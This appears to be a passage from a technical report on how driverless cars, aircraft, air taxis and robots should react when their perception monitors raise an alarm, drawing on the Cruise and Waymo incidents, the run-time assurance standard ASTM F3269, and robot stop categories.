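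The monitoring may miss unsafe stops. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE pointed out in a working paper, *ADS* (2026), that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place or when conflicts occurred on the way there. A car that stopped safely but blocked a fire station might not appear in the statistics on failed fallbacks.

Regulation 185 will enter into force on the date set in its text, except in countries that object or decline to apply it, according to a notice dated 30 July from the United Nations (2026).

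The US regulator NHTSA reports in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles and to draft its first major guidance for their developers since 2017. An opinion article on Streetsblog argues that the standards should require manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops.

### The car that pulled over

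On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the event from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. A human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck the woman first, at 35 km/h, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. These are the main events after that, with times relative to the Cruise car's impact:

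| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would have avoided contact |
| −0.3 s | The perception system classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
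| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it gradually slows down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Without the wheel-slip response, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. This simple check on the car's own motion limited the harm, even though the software never recognised that a person was underneath.

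The collision detector fired but misclassified the collision, which led to the wrong reaction. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on factors such as the impact's location and severity. Because it had classified the collision as lateral, it pulled over. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that, it says, would have kept the car stationary.

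The commissioned technical report identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman suggests considering functional insufficiencies as well. He notes that SAE defines a "minimal risk condition" as merely a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone underneath it. A short wait for remote staff would be justified even if it held up traffic. The software had also recently tracked a nearby pedestrian and then lost her. A developer could treat such a disappearance as an alarm that keeps the car still.

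Regulation 157's ban on moving again might not have prevented this, even if it had applied in California. The ban covers a stop at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre, but the Cruise car had stopped after emergency braking and was only starting its manoeuvre. The regulation allows a car to drive off automatically after an emergency stop.

### The cars that waited

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because its cars had drawn criticism for blocking streets. Waymo's cars also blocked streets on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

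The cars detected that the traffic lights were dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

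A reaction that is safe for one car can fail when many cars need it at the same time. Suppose 40 remote assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 80 requests a minute. If requests rise from 20 to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. Testing cars individually would not reveal this delay, because it depends on how many alarms share a cause.

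Stopped cars can also delay one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, observes that some of the cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release them in a particular order. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. He also wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that pausing in an active lane would not automatically qualify. US senator Markey (2026) reports that companies' policies and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

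Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. Fewer confirmation requests should mean shorter queues, but also fewer chances for a person to correct a bad decision. Waymo's account does not include how often the confirmation checks had changed what a car did, so it is hard to judge how much the change reduces safety.

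### In the way of an ambulance

Stopping can also endanger people outside the car. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called on developers to focus on the problem immediately and announced meetings with them by the end of the month.

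In the full letter, NHTSA (2026) calls the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency", and adds that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. A better OOD detector would solve only part of the problem. It might flag smoke and flares as unfamiliar in time to keep a car out of the scene, but a car that reacted by stopping in its lane could still block the ambulance. The car also needs to recognise where responders have to pass, or allow responders to move it.

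California has set time limits for human help. Landes reports in *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars* that state rules effective from July 2026 require manufacturers to respond to emergency responders within 30 seconds and set a two-minute limit for clearing vehicles. If those limits also applied during a power cut, the seven-minute queue in the example above would break both.

### Attacks that provoke a stop

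An attacker may want to trigger the detector to make a car stop, whether to rob its passenger, block a road, or cause a rear-end collision. This is probably easier than fooling the model without triggering the detector, because the attacker only has to make the scene look abnormal. A strange poster beside the road might be enough, and a more sensitive detector would be easier to trigger.

There is little public evidence of people deliberately provoking unwanted braking, but accidental cases show that other road users can cause it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) describes cars that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise identified eight collisions that may have been related. It maintained that such braking was very rare and disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, but recalled the software on 1,194 vehicles to close the investigation.

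Anyone can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it. A poster that triggers the detector is worse because it can work on every passing car while the attacker is somewhere else. The attacker gains less if developers reserve a full stop for stronger evidence. If the camera detector raises an alarm but lidar and radar detect no obstacle, the car could slow from 50 to 30 km/h for 100 metres, which would delay it by about five seconds. If 200 driverless cars passed the poster in a day, the total delay would be about 16 minutes, without the poster stopping any of them.

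The car must not ignore the alarm, because a patterned jacket can trigger the detector while hiding its wearer from the perception model. A car that treated the pattern as a prank could hit that person. A sensible rule is to slow gently when the detector fires, and to brake fully if any reliable sensor measures a solid object in the car's path. When no collision is imminent, gentle braking also gives following drivers more time to react.

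The car should react only while the evidence of a problem lasts. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the whole encounter. If a car applied a similar rule to stopping, one brief disturbance could immobilise it. A car that needs to stop can continue slowly to a place away from the junction, provided its other sensors show the way is clear. This makes it harder for an attacker to choose exactly where the car ends up.

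Attackers could also try to overload the remote assistants by triggering the detectors of many cars at once. If 20 cars raise an alarm at the same poster, the fleet operator can have one person assess all the requests together. But if the cars were then told to ignore all alarms at that location, the detector would no longer protect anyone there. The assistant should instead clear only the poster, for a limited time, and leave the detector active for everything else in the frame.

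## What should an aircraft or a robot do when its detector fires?

An aeroplane needs forward speed to stay in the air, so it cannot stop and wait when its camera model becomes unreliable. Many robots can stop within a fraction of a second, but some would drop a load, fall over or injure someone by doing so. For aeroplanes and these robots, the developer has to provide another response to an alarm and show that it works from any position the machine may be in.

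### Switching to a simpler function

Aviation engineers use an approach called run-time assurance. A complex function that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, controls the aircraft. If that function stops behaving acceptably, a simpler, verified one takes over. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal for replacing control software safely.

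The standards body ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269, places four components around the complex function:

1. An input manager checks incoming data and passes on only what the other components can rely on.
2. A safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both.
3. A switch selects which function's commands reach the aircraft.
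4. One or more recovery functions generate commands meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, developers must build these components as rigorously as the complex function's task requires. This limits which detectors can serve as the safety monitor. Engineers can verify a rule that compares height and speed with fixed limits, but an autoencoder is itself a neural network, so it is hard to verify for the same reasons as the model it checks. The autoencoder could still run beside the model, with a verified monitor guarding against failures of both.

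Coverage in ASTM F3269 means that, at every operating point, the aircraft has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe. This is unrelated to diagnostic coverage. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation there. Under the standard, any violation of the predefined safety bounds also counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. A detector that catches 90 per cent of a model's errors at every operating point would therefore not be enough if the other 10 per cent could take the aircraft past those bounds.

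One aim of the standard is to let developers upgrade the complex function without repeating most of the certification. This is useful for neural networks, which developers often retrain. But the monitor and recovery function must then work in every situation the new network can create. In the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, described earlier, a collision monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the network improved.

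### When is switching safe?

The monitor has to switch while the recovery function can still succeed. Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. It is descending at 5 metres per second, the monitor and switch take half a second, and the recovery function then accelerates the drone upwards at 2 metres per second squared. The drone loses

5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 9 metres

before it stops descending, so the monitor must act at 39 metres or higher. At twice the descent rate, the drone loses 30 metres and the monitor must act at 60.

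*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to make this check. The developer can calculate in advance a set of states within which the aircraft can remain safe, or the monitor can repeatedly project the recovery function's path a short time ahead. Both need the drone's height and speed, which must come from a source other than the camera model in doubt.

Switching early is safer but interrupts more flights. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the timing as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. It assumes that predicting whether an aircraft will be safe over the next few moments is far simpler than navigating the whole route. That is plausible for predicting height above flat ground, but less so for predicting whether a person will walk onto a landing site.

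The developer must also decide when to return control to the complex function. If the drone in the example hands control back at 39 metres, the complex function may make it descend again at once, and control will alternate between the two functions. Requiring the drone to reach 50 metres first would reduce this risk. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised manufacturers that repeated recoveries in one flight may indicate that the complex function is not working properly.

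### A neural network steers on the ground

An aircraft that is taxiing can stop, which makes it an easier case than one in flight. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network estimates the position of the runway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The main hazard is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway.

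Most of the monitors measure the cross-track error, the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up velocity measurements from GPS | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | Replaces GPS when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and corrects its position |
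| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements | Used when both other sources are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | Helps the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

The order makes sense because small measurement errors accumulate. Over a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second produces a position error of 6 metres, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces one of 18 metres.

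The fallback has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose the aircraft points 5 degrees away from the centreline at 25 knots and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It drifts 3.6 metres sideways in the 41 metres it needs to stop. At half the speed, it stops in 10 metres and drifts 0.9 metres. The system therefore chooses a command using both the current and the predicted cross-track error.

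To test the system, Cofer's team deliberately used poorly trained networks. One trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

These runs show that the switching works, but Cofer gives no rates of excursions or unnecessary stops. The monitors were also well suited to this defect, because changing light does not affect GPS. Dirt on the lens while GPS was unavailable would be a harder case, because the computer vision monitor also needs a camera image.

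Of the four monitors, the network confidence monitor is the most like an input detector, and Cofer uses it mainly to decide when the aircraft may resume. The position monitors are meant to keep the aircraft on the runway, and they can still intervene if the confidence monitor wrongly accepts an image.

Stopping on an active runway can be dangerous because another aircraft may be about to land. He and Schumann studied a similar centreline system at NASA, in which a monitor can respond to poor image conditions by switching to a different neural network or a conventional controller. The aircraft can then keep moving, provided the replacement does not fail on the same images.

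### An alarm during landing

Suppose an aircraft approaches a runway at 70 metres per second, guided by a camera model like the one Dario and colleagues tested. Their operating range runs from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. Assume the aircraft descends at 3 degrees, or about 3.7 metres each second, towards a point 300 metres past the start of the runway.

| | Alarm at 3 nautical miles | Alarm at 0.08 nautical miles |
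|---|---|---|
| Time to the start of the runway | 79 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Height above the runway | 307 metres | 23 metres |
| Going around | Time to prepare the climb | The aircraft must begin to pull up within seconds |
| Handing over | A pilot has time to assess the situation | The pilot must already be following the approach |
| Continuing on other instruments | Time to compare them and switch | They must already be running and agree |

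In a go-around, the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. If it starts to pull up two seconds after the alarm and accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared, it loses 14 metres of height before it starts to climb. After the late alarm, it would come within about 9 metres of the runway. If the pull-up began more than about four and a half seconds after the alarm, the wheels would touch the ground. Jet engines also need several seconds to reach full power from idle.

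If a pilot needs ten seconds to take over, the aircraft travels 700 metres and descends 37 metres in that time, which is acceptable after the early alarm but impossible after the late one.

Continuing on other instruments avoids both problems if the runway and aircraft have suitable equipment, such as a radio landing system. The closer the aircraft is to the runway, the more accurate these instruments must be. On this descent path, a height error of 5 metres moves the touchdown point by 95 metres. The aircraft has time to correct such an error 3 nautical miles out, but little time just before the runway.

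A measure of uncertainty would be more useful to a landing aircraft than a simple alarm, because the aircraft could tolerate a large uncertainty far from the runway and require a smaller one as it descends. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) proposes a network that estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from runway images, with a calibrated uncertainty for its predictions. But a network calibrated on familiar images may still give unrealistic uncertainties on unfamiliar ones.

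The aircraft can also wait for more evidence while it is still far from the runway. At 10 frames a second, the camera records about 770 frames between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles out. If every alarm caused a go-around, and the developer allowed one false go-around in 1,000 landings, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one frame in 770,000. The three runway monitors discussed earlier together wrongly rejected 31 per cent of test images, a far higher rate.

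Pilots already have a deadline for a similar decision. In many instrument approaches, they must go around if they cannot see the runway by a set height, often about 60 metres. On the path above, the aircraft descends to that height 12 seconds before it reaches the runway. A developer could use the same point as the deadline for resolving earlier alarms, but would still have to decide how the aircraft should respond to later ones.

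An aircraft that goes around still has to land before it runs out of fuel. Whether a second attempt will help depends on what caused the alarm. Low sun may not be a problem if the aircraft approaches from the other direction, and a backup sensor can replace a broken camera. But Ferreira and colleagues advise that after detecting a new kind of object, the system should not rely on getting a better prediction. If unfamiliar runway markings caused the alarm, the aircraft should use other instruments or go to another airport.

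### A hovering air taxi

An air taxi that can hover has more choices. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at the German Aerospace Center of a model that detects people on such a vehicle's landing site. The aircraft must not start to land if anyone there could be harmed.

They specified that the model should work at heights of 20 to 50 metres, at speeds of up to 10 metres per second and with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. A small drone then made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. Some of the flights were deliberately outside these limits. The team labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images:

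| | All flights | Flights within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins found | 51% | 87% |

The limits clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, though the size of the difference depends on how many bad flights the team included. Even within the limits, the model missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, and an ODD monitor is not designed to detect those misses.

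For one flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the image. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges fell. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01, well below the lowest value of 0.1 in the comparison flights, so a simple threshold would have separated the two groups, at least for this kind of blur.

In the design by Torens and colleagues, when a monitor raises an alarm, the system treats the model's output as untrusted and turns on a warning light. A counter shows how many images were outside the limits in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can always see the camera image and may abort the flight. The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot, so the tests did not include an automatic reaction.

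One proposal is that after a false detection of a person, an air taxi could hover and check again, fly to another landing site or ask a pilot for help. But hovering uses battery power, and an attacker who caused false detections at several sites could leave the aircraft with nowhere to land.

The model is also outside its ODD for the last 20 metres of every landing, so the aircraft must complete its check above that height or use another sensor. If it descends at 2 metres per second, those 20 metres take ten seconds, long enough for a person about 14 metres away to walk onto the landing site.

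### Three ways to stop a robot

Stopping is a good reaction for many robots. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to any obstacle. If the robot brakes in time, standing still is usually safe.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | What the machine does |
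|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately |
| 1 | Brings the movement to a controlled stop, then cuts power |
| 2 | Brings the movement to a controlled stop and keeps the motors powered |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, also provides for a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger automatically and which allows an orderly restart. An input detector's alarm would suit a protective stop better than an emergency stop, which is meant for a person to trigger. If the motors stay powered after the stop, the robot must also check that it remains still.

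None of these categories is safe for every task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. It suggests that the right response may be to move to a lower-risk state in a way that depends on the task.

Suppose a robot arm is holding a metal part 1.5 metres above the floor with a vacuum gripper. If a category 0 stop also switches off the vacuum pump, the part may hit the floor at more than 5 metres per second. The gripper needs its own stored vacuum or a mechanical lock, unless the robot sets the part down before cutting power.

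If a robot arm has clamped a person's hand against a table, stopping may keep the hand trapped, because with the power off the brakes can hold the arm in place until someone releases them. A robot that still has power could back away, but it must move in the direction that relieves the pressure. Force sensors in its joints may indicate that direction more reliably than the camera model that triggered the alarm.

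A humanoid robot that loses power will probably fall. If it behaved like a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall, leaning by 2 degrees, it would hit the ground after about one and a half seconds, with its head moving at 7 metres per second. A category 1 stop is safer if the robot uses the powered phase to sit down. A category 2 stop can keep it upright only if the controller keeps making balancing movements.

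The right reaction for a surgical robot can change within seconds. Holding a blade still may cut tissue that moves as the patient breathes, but pulling it out may also cause injury. If the tool is clamping an artery, opening the clamp could cause bleeding. The robot may need to stop advancing, maintain its grip and let the surgeon take over. The developer has to specify the reaction separately for each tool and stage of the operation.

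### Reachable safe states and credit

The domains differ mainly in whether the machine can reach a safe state after an alarm:

| Machine | Possible safe state | Can the machine always reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car with emergency braking and an attentive driver | Braking system off | Yes, if the driver can take over the task |
| Wheeled robot on a level floor | Standing still | Usually, if it has enough braking distance |
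| Taxiing aircraft | Standing still | Not if it is on an active runway |
| Driverless car | Stopped away from traffic | Often not immediately |
| Aeroplane on approach | Safely landed | Only by completing a landing, here or elsewhere |
| Hovering air taxi | Landed on a clear site | Only while it has power and a usable site |
| Humanoid robot | Sitting or lying down | Only with enough power and control to lower itself |
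| Surgical robot | Depends on the operation | No single state is always safe |

Developers can sometimes make a safe state reachable by restricting where a machine operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German project for unmanned cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated one. This may destroy the aircraft, but it protects people on the ground. It would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

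The reachable state affects how much risk a detector can remove. Let c be the share of dangerous errors that the detector catches, and r the share of those catches after which the machine still reaches a safe state. The share of dangerous errors that the detector and its reaction make harmless is

d = c × r

Suppose a landing detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous errors, but a third of those catches come less than 7.5 seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway. If a pilot needs ten seconds to begin the go-around, those alarms are too late, and d is 60 per cent. Under the assumptions above, an automatic go-around that starts within two seconds could recover from all the errors the detector catches, which would raise d to 90 per cent without changing the detector.

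The developer must still subtract the harm caused by unnecessary reactions from the detector's safety benefit. A wheeled robot may lose a few seconds of work to a false stop. If a humanoid falls whenever its detector triggers a category 0 stop, even a detector with high coverage could make the robot more dangerous.
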